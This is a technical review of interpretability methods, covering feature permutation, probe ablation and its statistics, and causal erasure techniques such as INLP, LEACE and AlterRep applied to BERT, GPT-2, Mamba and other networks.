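Shuffling a feature across examples, also called permuting it, is cheap and leaves the feature's own distribution unchanged. But it breaks the feature's relation to the others. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of testing how much pregnancy matters in a model that also knows each person's sex, which requires predictions for pregnant men. (This is Giles Hooker; the ROAR paper is by Sara Hooker. A later version of the shuffling paper adds Zhou as an author.)

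In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The models were neural networks and random forests, which average many decision trees, each trained on 2,000 examples. When all the features were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly. When the first two features, both with a weight of 1, had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked them above the other three features with that weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. With linear regressions, shuffling still gave the correct order.

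Hooker and Mentch attribute this to extrapolation. If two features nearly always rise together, shuffling one creates examples where one is high and the other low, and the model has no training data for such combinations. In a second simulation, only one of two correlated features affected the outcome. In regions without training data, the forests' predictions also varied with the useless feature, so shuffling made it look important. Neural networks trained on such data gave very different predictions from each other in those regions.

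They also tried deleting a feature and retraining, shuffling it and retraining, and drawing new values for it that fit the other features. These methods ranked the features in the same order, and they gave the two correlated features less importance than before, since each can partly replace the other. The choice of method also matters on real data. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high when they shuffled it without retraining and quite low when they retrained the model.

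In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) try to make shuffling produce realistic examples. They put each feature on a normal scale, predict it from the other features, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the result back to the original scale. They prove that the new examples follow the original distribution if the features are jointly normal once each is on a normal scale (a Gaussian copula). Two layers of a network are unlikely to meet this condition. If B determines A exactly, the only A that fits B is the original one, so a perfect version of the method would leave A unchanged.

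Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, compare 26 methods that remove features. They prove that only one way of removing A from a fixed classifier is consistent with the laws of probability and a given distribution of the data, which is to average the classifier's predictions over the values that A could take:

q(y|b) = Σ p(a|b) q(y|a,b), summed over the values a

If the full probe's probabilities are correct, this average is the true p(y|b), which a perfect retrained probe would also give. In the example with Y = A + B, averaging the fixed probe's outputs gives 1.9B and an error of 0.19, the same as retraining. Filling in the mean of A approximates the average well if the features are independent and the model is linear, but Covert and colleagues note that these conditions rarely hold in practice.

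### Keeping the two probes comparable

Even after retraining, the probes can differ in more than whether they have A. Deleting A or filling it with zeros leaves the full probe with more weights to learn from the same examples. By a standard approximation for models without regularisation, each useless weight raises cross-entropy on new text by 1/(2n ln 2) bits, where n is the number of training examples. With two possible tags, 10,000 training words and a useless layer of 1,024 numbers, the full probe's cross-entropy would be about 0.07 bits higher than the reduced probe's. If the layer instead added 0.05 bits of information about the tags, removing it would still appear to help.

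Replacing A with noise of equal dimension gives both probes the same number of weights, so the effect of fitting extra weights roughly cancels. The best noise is usually A itself, shuffled across examples before retraining, since this preserves the scale of its values and the correlations among them. Hooker and Mentch give this as the reason that shuffling and retraining allowed a better statistical comparison than deletion in earlier work.

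Noise can also create a false drop. If A is a linear function of B, the full probe has no new directions to overfit, but a reduced probe with 1,024 noisy inputs does. The reduced probe could therefore do 0.07 bits worse even though A adds nothing. It makes sense to train reduced probes both with and without the noise, choose the better one on validation data, and count only the remaining drop.

The probes also need the same number of tuning attempts and the same rule for choosing among them, but their learning rates and weight decays can differ.

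### What accuracy can hide

Even with well-matched probes, accuracy can miss a loss of information, as it does for some strongly relevant features. Suppose that B alone makes every word 80% likely to be a noun. Adding A raises the probability to 99% for half of the words and lowers it to 61% for the other half. A noun is the best guess in every case, so accuracy is 80% with or without A. Cross-entropy changes:

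- without A: −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits
- with A, at 99%: 0.08 bits
- with A, at 61%: 0.96 bits
- average with A: 0.52 bits

Removing A therefore loses about 0.20 bits, over a quarter of the uncertainty that B leaves. Accuracy changes only if A changes which tag is most probable for some words. Rong and colleagues point out that mutual information sets upper and lower limits on the best possible accuracy but doesn't determine it.

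Here too, the measured loss depends on how A is removed. Shuffling A without retraining the probe would raise cross-entropy by 0.57 bits, almost three times the true loss. This is because the probe would still give half of the words a 99% chance of being nouns, when a fifth of those words would be verbs. Averaging the probe's two predictions gives every word an 80% chance of being a noun, and cross-entropy then rises by the correct 0.20 bits.

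Cross-entropy is the better main measure when the question is about information, but accuracy is worth reporting too, because a few overconfident mistakes can dominate cross-entropy.

### Testing whether a drop is noise

Suppose the full probe tags 97% of 2,000 test words correctly and the reduced probe tags 96% of the same words correctly. They mostly make the same mistakes, but the full probe alone is right on 24 words and the reduced probe alone on 4. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is then 1 ± 0.5 points, and if the two probes were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 5,000. Treating the results as two separate samples would ignore the shared mistakes and widen the interval to 1 ± 1.1 points, which includes zero.

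A paired comparison also works in bits. The drop is the full probe's log probability of the correct tag minus the reduced probe's, averaged over test words. In the example with 99% and 61%, 1,000 independent test words would give a drop of 0.20 ± 0.04 bits. Words in the same sentence are not independent, so resampling whole sentences gives a safer interval.

Leave-one-covariate-out inference, or LOCO, is a general version of this comparison. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, fit a model with and without one feature on part of the data, and then measure how much the prediction error increases on new examples. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) writes the quantity for any loss ℓ:

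LOCO = E[ℓ(reduced model) − ℓ(full model)]

If ℓ is −log₂ of the probability given to the correct tag, this is the expected drop in bits. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) notes that the definition extends easily to removing several features at once, as ablating a layer requires. It also proposes the median increase instead of the mean, because inference about the median is valid under weaker assumptions. The median could be a poor choice for tagging, because if A helps only with ambiguous words and these make up a tenth of the corpus, the median increase is zero however much A helps with them.

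An interval of this kind treats the two trained probes as fixed. Another random seed would give slightly different probes, so researchers should also repeat the training. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, five seeds for each probe give an interval of about ±0.6 points for the drop, which is too wide to confirm a drop of half a point. In Hooker and colleagues' random control, the drop was 13 points and the uncertainty over five runs was 0.13 points, so variation between seeds could not explain the drop. Linear probes trained to convergence vary little between seeds, so resampling their training sentences is more useful.

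None of these tests detects an error that recurs in every run. If the reduced probe always stops training too early, a large sample and many seeds will make the false drop look more certain. Liang and colleagues also measured statistically reliable but false benefits from routing features that were useless.

### Limits on showing that A adds nothing

A stronger test would check whether A adds any information about Y beyond what B provides. If it adds none, Y and A are conditionally independent given B, which is equivalent to I(Y;A|B) = 0. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) consider tests of conditional independence for variables with a joint probability density. They prove that if a test falsely detects added information at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which A adds nothing, then it also detects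 added information at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which A does add something, at any sample size.

The reason is roughly as follows. If A adds information about Y beyond what B provides, we can change the digits of B far past the tenth decimal place so that they encode A. B now determines A, so A adds nothing. But the original and altered datasets look practically the same in any finite sample, so a test that detects A's contribution in the original data will also wrongly report one in the altered data. The same argument applies when Y is a tag.

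Every useful test therefore has to assume something, for example that Y depends smoothly on B or that linear probes can extract whatever matters. A non-significant drop doesn't establish that A contains no information, since the test may have had little power to detect it. It is much easier to defend a claim that removing A reduces the information linear probes extract by at most 0.01 bits, with a confidence interval to support it. The theorem also limits positive findings, because B may contain the same information in a form that the probes couldn't extract, as is often the case between layers of a network.

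*The leave-one-covariate-out conditional randomization test* (2020) instead assumes that we know how A is distributed given B. In this type of test, the researcher draws fake copies of A from that distribution, measures the benefit of each copy in the same way as for the real A, and compares the results. If A adds nothing, the real A is just one more draw, so with 19 fake copies it would come first at most 5% of the time. If B determines A, the fake copies are all identical to A and the test correctly finds no contribution. For word vectors, researchers would have to estimate the distribution of A given B, and a poor estimate could bring back the false alarms.

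### How much a drop or its absence should count

How strongly a drop suggests that A is informative depends on how often informative and uninformative features each produce one. The table compares two ablation designs, using numbers invented for illustration. "Informative" means that A is associated with the tag, whether or not B repeats the information. The researcher starts at even odds that A is informative.

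| | Strict design | Lax design |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a drop if A is informative | 30% | 95% |
| Chance of a drop if A is not informative | 2% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio after a drop | 15 | 2.4 |
| Probability that A is informative after a drop | 94% | 70% |
| Likelihood ratio after no drop | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Probability that A is informative after no drop | 42% | 8% |

In the strict design, B repeats much of what A contains, and the researcher tunes both probes well and counts only large drops. A drop is then strong evidence that A holds task information. Finding no drop is only weak evidence against this, because 70% of informative features would produce no drop, compared with 98% of useless ones (0.70 / 0.98 ≈ 0.71). In the lax design, B repeats little of A, and the researcher tunes the reduced probe carelessly and counts any drop. A drop is then weak evidence, but finding none is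 strong evidence that A is uninformative, because only 5% of informative features would produce no drop, compared with 60% of useless ones (0.05 / 0.60 ≈ 0.08).

Researchers can estimate how often a useless feature produces a drop by running the whole comparison, including tuning, many times with a shuffled copy of A. This estimate misses false drops that occur because A is an easier-to-read version of B, since shuffling destroys that relationship. Researchers can also plant a weak signal of known size in A, as Liang and colleagues did, to estimate how often the design detects a real one.

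Repeating a flawed ablation adds less evidence than it seems to. Five independent drops in the lax design would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 76. If all five come from the same badly tuned reduced probe, they provide little more evidence than a single drop, which has a ratio of 2.4.

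## From information present to information the network uses

Suppose someone adds an extra number to every vector in one of BERT's layers, 1 for nouns and 0 for other words, and BERT's later computations all give it zero weight. Removing this number would make a probe trained on those vectors less accurate at tagging nouns, but it wouldn't change BERT's own predictions. So a drop in the probe's accuracy, however large, doesn't show that the network uses the removed features.

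To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers change the network's vectors while it runs and check whether its output changes. If BERT relies on parts of speech to predict words, erasing part-of-speech information from its vectors should make its predictions worse. It is hard to erase this information completely without changing anything else.

### Amnesic probing and nullspace projection

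Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erase a property from BERT's vectors with iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Collect BERT's vectors for 100,000 words, each labelled with the property.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels. Its weights define one or more directions in the space of vectors.
3. Remove each vector's component along those directions. For a single direction w of length 1, the vector h becomes h′ = h − (h·w)w.
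4. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors and repeat, until the classifier is at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Apply all the removals to BERT's vectors, let BERT finish its computation, and measure how well it predicts words.

For example, let h = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8). Then h·w is 2.6 and h′ is (1.44, −1.08). Since h′·w is zero, the old classifier gets no information from h′. The vector still has two coordinates, so the next part of the network can process it as usual.

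Removing hundreds of directions would harm BERT whatever information they contained, so Elazar and colleagues also remove the same number of random directions and compare the damage. In a second control, they append the correct labels, encoded as 32 trainable numbers, to the erased vectors and retrain the part of BERT that follows. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the labels is enough to explain the damage.

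The table gives their results for BERT's last layer, where each vector has 768 numbers. The input included the word to be predicted, so BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal (%) | Word accuracy, property erased (%) | Word accuracy, labels given back (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
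| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

The evidence is clearest for coarse parts of speech, where erasing the property lowers BERT's accuracy by 32 points and removing random directions lowers it by 4. The evidence is much weaker for dependency labels, because erasure leaves so little of the vector that removing random directions does almost as much damage. Probes can read phrase boundaries with over 80% accuracy, yet erasing them slightly improves BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a high probe score doesn't mean the network uses the property. They also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure,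 but six properties are too few to measure a correlation.

When BERT had to guess a hidden word, erasing coarse part-of-speech information lowered its accuracy on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences it replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final", errors one would expect if it had lost part-of-speech information. But English has few determiners, so the directions that separate them from other words probably also contain much of the information that identifies "the". Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from losing information about the specific word rather than its part of speech.

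In related work on GPT-2, Li and colleagues removed whole attention heads, the components that move information between words. For each linguistic property, they removed the 96 heads most essential to it, kept the other 48, and measured how much worse GPT-2 predicted text. Removing the heads for semantic roles (who did what to whom) raised cross-entropy by only 0.1 more than removing 96 random heads. They too found that probe accuracy was a poor guide to a property's importance. But a head may have several functions, so discarding it can remove much more than one property.

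### Erasing more than the property

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these experiments, and the random control gave a different result. They compared INLP with two methods that remove only one direction per class. For each class, mean projection subtracts the average vector of all other words from the class average and deletes the resulting direction. LEACE is more elaborate and provably removes all linearly readable information.

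So few directions can be enough because deleting all differences between the class averages gives every class the same average vector. A linear probe's scores are linear in the vector, so every class also has the same average scores. Cross-entropy is convex in those scores, so a class's average loss is at least the loss at its average scores. Therefore, no linear probe can have a lower cross-entropy than the best constant prediction.

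The table shows BERT's word accuracy, in per cent, after each method and after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy was 94.12% before any removal.

| Property | INLP | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

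For dependency labels and fine parts of speech, INLP did less damage than random removal. It needed 779 and 765 projections, which leaves almost nothing of a 768-number vector, so neither result is evidence about the property. Mean projection and LEACE removed 41 and 45 directions for the same two properties and did much more damage than random removal.

The evidence therefore still supports the conclusion that BERT uses these properties, and it is stronger than before for dependency labels, but the original effect sizes do not hold up. Erasing coarse part-of-speech information reduced performance by 32 points in the original study, 21 in the repeat with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. Most of the original loss probably came from removing other information, although INLP's larger deletions may also have destroyed some part-of-speech information that was not linearly readable.

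Removing only 12 random directions out of 768 is a weak control, because BERT's vectors may vary very little along them. Jiang used a stricter control in other networks, choosing random directions along which the vectors vary about as much as along the probe's direction. Deleting them reduced task accuracy by at most 0.4%, so the amount of variation removed doesn't explain the damage from deleting a probe's direction.

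Giving the labels back is a weaker control than it looks. After erasure with mean projection or LEACE, it returned BERT's accuracy to about 97%. But Elazar and colleagues found that appending the labels to intact vectors and retraining also raises accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so the recovered scores include a gain that doesn't depend on the erasure. The labels may also help BERT make up for something else that the erasure removed.

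Sometimes no linear method can remove one property without damaging others. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained small networks to compress 16 input features into 4 numbers and reconstruct them. In some of these networks, two features F and G point in opposite directions along one axis. Erasing F with LEACE raised the error in reconstructing G from 0.020 to 0.044.

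If the two directions have cosine ρ, removing F's direction leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the squared length of G's direction, which is 36% when ρ = 0.8. A slanted projection can remove F and preserve G exactly, but it must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), or about 1.67 for the same ρ. When the directions coincide or are opposite, no linear map can do both.

### Training a new probe after the deletion

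Many studies skip the iteration and delete only the one direction a probe found. They interpret a large fall in the network's accuracy as a sign that the network needs the property, and no fall as a sign that it doesn't. To test whether the deletion removes the property, Jiang trained a new probe on the vectors afterwards.

As they processed a sequence, the small networks had to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd (Parity) or how deeply nested the current bracket was (Dyck). After the probe's direction was deleted from a transformer's first layer on Dyck, a new probe had an accuracy of 1.000, the same as before. In the last layer of Mamba, a different kind of sequence model, accuracy on Parity went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

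Jiang explains the result with a vector that contains the label twice, h = (y, y). Suppose the probe uses the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly. If the network also uses the first coordinate, its accuracy collapses even though y is still present. If the network uses the second, its accuracy doesn't change even though it depends on y. So the size of the drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the network could do its task without y.

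An ordinary probe trained on two identical copies might use both, and deleting its direction would then remove both. But the problem can also arise without exact copies. Let y be −1 or 1, let n be noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and let h = (y + n, n). The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first and gets y exactly. Deleting this direction leaves y/2 + n in both coordinates, and a new probe is still right about 99% of the time. Because the second coordinate is a suppressor variable, the probe's direction isn't the same as the direction between the class averages. The class averages differ only in the first coordinate, and deleting that coordinate would have removed y completely.

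A large fall in accuracy supports the narrower claim that the network relies on *something* along the probe's direction, provided that deleting comparable random directions does far less harm. On Dyck, deleting the probe's direction lowered the transformer's accuracy by close to a third. A fall near zero supports very little, especially when the vectors hardly vary along the deleted direction, as in a pretrained Mamba on Parity, where the deletion lowered accuracy by 0.02%.

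### What fuller erasure costs the network

Jiang then used INLP to remove directions until linear probes reached chance or the method hit a fixed limit. The losses are relative:

relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

A loss of 1 means the network is reduced to guessing. On Parity and a third task, which involves permutations, the small networks had lost at most 4.9% when one direction was deleted. With fuller erasure, they lost between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, compared with at most 3.9% for random removal of the same size. Two larger pretrained models, Pythia and Mamba, lost 0.71 and 0.89 on Parity, compared with less than 0.03 for random directions.

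These results reverse the earlier impression that the networks didn't use parity, but they are less secure than the averages suggest. In the pretrained models, linear probes reached chance in only 4 of 16 cases, so Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds. The standard deviation for Pythia was 0.35, half its loss. On Dyck the comparison is much weaker, because removing 256 random directions from Pythia's 768 already caused a loss of 0.42.

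Parity has only two values, so deleting one direction, the difference between the class averages, should be enough to defeat linear probes. But INLP removed on average between 66 and 100 of the small networks' 128 directions. Some of these directions may have mattered to the network for other reasons, and a random control can't detect this because it doesn't remove the same directions. Repeating the test with mean projection or LEACE would show how much of the loss remains.

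One small Mamba network shows the limit of linear erasure. After INLP removed 23 directions from its last layer, a new probe scored 0.514 on Parity, about chance, but the network still solved the task as well as before. It presumably used information in the vector that linear probes couldn't read.

### Measuring completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure erasure by two standards. An intervention is complete if it fully changes the target property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. (This is the sense of "selectivity" in Elazar and colleagues' work and has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.)

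Their task is to choose between "lock" and "locks" in a sentence like "the boy with the keys … the door". The target property is whether the subject, "boy", is singular. The property to be spared is whether the noun just before the verb, "keys", is singular. They train separate validation probes for both properties on unmodified BERT vectors, then apply them to modified ones. For erasing a property with two values, completeness is

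completeness = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is the validation probe's probability for "singular", and the result is an average over examples. Selectivity is 1 if the probe's predictions about the other noun don't change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two.

They compare erasure with methods that replace the property's value, for example by making a singular subject look plural. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the vector to the other side of their decision boundaries. FGSM changes the vector in the way that most affects an MLP probe. RLACE, like INLP, erases linearly. The scores are for BERT's last layer.

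| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | erases | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erases | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | replaces, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | replaces, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

After INLP, the validation probe's predictions are on average about as confident as an 83% to 17% split. Much of the information may remain, or the probe may be confidently wrong because it has never been given a vector with no grammatical number. Canby and colleagues think the second explanation is likely, since no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. Their results were similar with linear validation probes, which INLP is designed to defeat, and this also supports the second explanation. Training a new probe on the erased vectors, as Jiang does, would show whether the information remains.

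Low completeness is therefore only weak evidence that erasure fails. The results for replacement are stronger. BERT normally chooses the right verb form 98.6% of the time, but with AlterRep its accuracy fell almost to zero at most settings. A network that had lost the information, or suffered general damage, would be right about half the time. Choosing the wrong form almost every time is specifically what we would expect if BERT uses the grammatical number it represents. This is not very surprising in the last layer, because BERT predicts the verb directly from that layer's vector.

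No method was reliable in every layer. Nonlinear replacement worked best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep, a linear method, worked best in layers 10 to 12, so a linear method that works near the output may not be reliable in the middle of a network.

### Erasing the answer itself

Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, tested amnesic probing on a task where they knew which two features determine the answer. The network has to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single noun phrase. For example, "every dog barks" implies "every poodle barks", but "some dog barks" does not imply "some poodle barks". The two features are whether the new noun is more general or more specific than the old one, and whether the context preserves truth when a noun becomes more general or when it becomes more specific.

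They used INLP to erase each feature from the last vector before the classifier, then both together, and finally the correct answer. The results below are for a RoBERTa model that was right 79.8% of the time before any erasure.

| Erased | Probe accuracy before (%) | Probe accuracy after (%) | Change in the model's accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the nouns | 80.6 | 40.2 | +0.1 |
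| Type of context | 87.7 | 41.4 | −0.1 |
| Both | 64.5 | 20.5 | +0.3 |
| The correct answer | 78.1 | 40.6 | −1.6 |

By the usual reasoning, the model uses neither feature and barely uses its own encoding of the answer to produce its output. In a second model, erasing the encoded answer lowered performance by 16.5 points, but erasing both features lowered it by less than 2. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the vectors are highly redundant and that INLP removed too few directions to affect performance.

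The last row is also puzzling given their argument that nonlinear information can be ignored because the model's final classifier is linear. A linear classifier that still gets 78% right is itself a linear probe that recovers the answer from the erased vectors. Either INLP's probes missed a direction that the classifier uses, or the classifier isn't linear. The second explanation is likely because RoBERTa's standard classifier has a nonlinear hidden layer.

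Elazar and colleagues' finding about phrase boundaries is open to the same objection. Phrase boundaries also have only two classes, INLP removed only 22 and 36 directions, and accuracy didn't fall. The experiment doesn't show that BERT makes no use of phrase boundaries at that point, although that may be true.

Rozanova and colleagues propose the opposite test, mnestic probing, which deletes everything except the directions that INLP found. The model's accuracy rose quickly as they added back the directions for the correct answer, for both features together, or for the relation between the nouns, and it rose faster and more steadily than with random directions. For the type of context, the advantage over random directions was too small to support a conclusion.

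This shows that the directions are close to sufficient for the model's decision, but not that they are necessary. With h = (y, y), a network that reads the first coordinate would pass the mnestic test for that coordinate even though the second also contains y. The random baseline also needs many repetitions, because keeping as few as three random directions could restore the model's full accuracy or leave it far lower, depending on the draw.

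### Information that survives linear tests

Samanta and colleagues first trained the output for feature F in small networks to stay near zero, while keeping the part that compresses the input fixed. The output's AUROC for detecting F fell to 0.505, where 0.5 is chance. Restoring only the output's old bias, a single number, raised the AUROC to 0.815. The networks still computed a useful score for F, but the score was below the threshold at which the output responds.

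They then trained only the other 15 outputs and let the internal representation change. The length of F's direction shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025, because F was disturbing the other predictions without helping them. The table shows how well newly trained probes could detect F from the internal vector. The nonlinear probe combines many decision trees.

| | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe with added noise |
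|---|---|---|---|
| Before training the other outputs | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| After | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |

A linear probe would no longer detect F, but the tree probe still does. The trace is so faint that noise equal to 10% of the vector's original typical size hides it completely. It resembles the far decimal digits in Shah and Peters' proof, which carry information that is hard for any real system to use.

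If linear probes fail after an erasure but the network's behaviour doesn't change, the network may be using information that remains in nonlinear form. If behaviour does change, the remaining trace doesn't matter much, because the network evidently couldn't use it to make up for the loss. These results come from toy networks with known features, so they show that such traces are possible but not how common they are in language models.

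### Readable but unused, and used but hard to read

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared probes with interventions in a vision transformer trained to count objects. The transformer divides an image into patches and computes a vector for each patch and a summary vector for the whole image. In activation patching, the researcher copies a vector from the run on one image into the run on another and checks whether the count changes.

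In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from the vectors of patches that contained an object, but copying one of these vectors from an image with two objects into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the last layers, copying these vectors had no effect, even though probes read the count from them with over 90% accuracy. The count became readable from the summary vector in the middle layers, but that vector affected the answer only in the last layers.

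Readable information can go unused here partly because of the network's design. If the classifier reads only the summary vector, as is standard, nothing can use the patches after the final layer. The opposite finding, that the network uses information the probe can't read, is more interesting but less certain. The linear probe was trained on only 750 of the dataset's 1,000 images, and each vector has 768 numbers, so the probe may have missed information that was there. Copying a vector also transfers everything in it, not only the count. In a test with three objects, copying one patch raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3, so the patch seems to carry a rough signal rather than an exact count.

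Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a single probe that detects truthfulness in the language model Gemma 2, which they told to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe, and again by how much a small change in each would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top 100 features in each list shared 12 features, whereas chance would give fewer than one.

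Deleting features on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Deleting features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. The probe-only features had the largest effect on the probe's output.

A difference in this direction is partly built in, because the researchers chose the shared features for their estimated effect on the model's answers. When they ranked features on half of the data and tested on the other half, the figures were 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. Probe-only features had less effect than shared ones but much more than random ones. The study is evidence that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which features matter, but it doesn't show that the features a probe relies on are useless to the model.

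Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, report a more complete separation between the information a network holds and the information it uses. Their model solves Sudoku and mazes by revising two internal states, a fast one and a slow one, over 16 steps. Probes detect broken Sudoku rules with about 88% accuracy and valid maze paths with up to 96%. Deleting the probes' directions had about as much effect as deleting random directions. They conclude that the model doesn't depend on the probes' directions.

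This is a reasonable claim about particular directions, but Jiang's objection applies if it is taken as a claim about the information, because they delete one direction at a time and a new probe might recover everything. Their other results make such recovery more plausible. Deleting the 50 most active sparse features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, and deleting 50 random features lowered it by 3.4. If the model spreads the information it needs over many features, deleting one direction should have little effect.

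The layer where a probe is most accurate can also differ from the layer where a deletion does the most harm. In Jiang's pretrained Pythia on Dyck, the probe was most accurate in the top layer, but deleting its direction did the most harm four layers lower, where performance fell by 30 points. In Mamba, the same deletion lowered performance by 0.7 points in the layer where the probe was most accurate and by 46 points four layers below it.

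### Compensation after an ablation

A network can also compensate for a deletion while processing the same input. Suppose one component adds 3 to the score of the correct answer. A second component usually adds 1, but adds 3 when the first is deleted. Deleting the first lowers the total from 4 to 3, so the first seems to contribute only 1, although it directly contributes 3. If the second component were held at its usual output, the deletion would lower the total by the full 3. Redundant copies have a similar effect, but they exist before the deletion, whereas compensation is a response to it.

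Elazar and colleagues found that BERT's later layers can recover a property erased from an earlier one. They erased coarse parts of speech from one layer, ran the remaining layers, and trained probes on their outputs. When the word was unmasked, the probes scored 6 to 13 points below normal if the erasure was in one of the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points below if it was in a later layer. A likely reason is that the vector still identifies the word after an early erasure, so the next layers can compute its part of speech again.

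When the word was hidden, BERT recovered much less from early erasures. After an erasure in the second layer, probes on later layers scored between 33% and 42%, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common tag.

This makes it harder to use erasure to locate where a network uses a property. With the word visible, erasing parts of speech did the most damage in layer 11, where it lowered performance by 41 points more than random removal did. Elazar and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT uses parts of speech mainly in its upper layers. But only one layer follows layer 11, so BERT has little opportunity to rebuild what was erased. With the word hidden, the damage was greatest around layer 3 and at layer 12, and BERT couldn't repair the early erasures. In both cases, the damage seems to depend on how much BERT can recover as well as on where it uses the property.

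Rodrigues and Kang's Sudoku model behaves similarly. Setting its slow state to zero at the first step lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, while doing so at the last step lowered it by 26.0. The early drop may be smaller because the state contains less of the solution at first, but the model also has 15 more steps to recover.

Compensation usually makes an effect look smaller, so it is a reason to distrust a null result but seldom a clear loss. In an input ablation, the researcher retrains the probe without A, which gives the probe a chance to compensate. Canby and colleagues object to retraining the network itself when testing what it uses, because retraining shows what the network *could* learn to use. A researcher who finds no effect can train probes on the later layers to check whether the property has returned. Erasing it again at every layer would prevent the network from rebuilding it,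 but each further erasure adds collateral damage.
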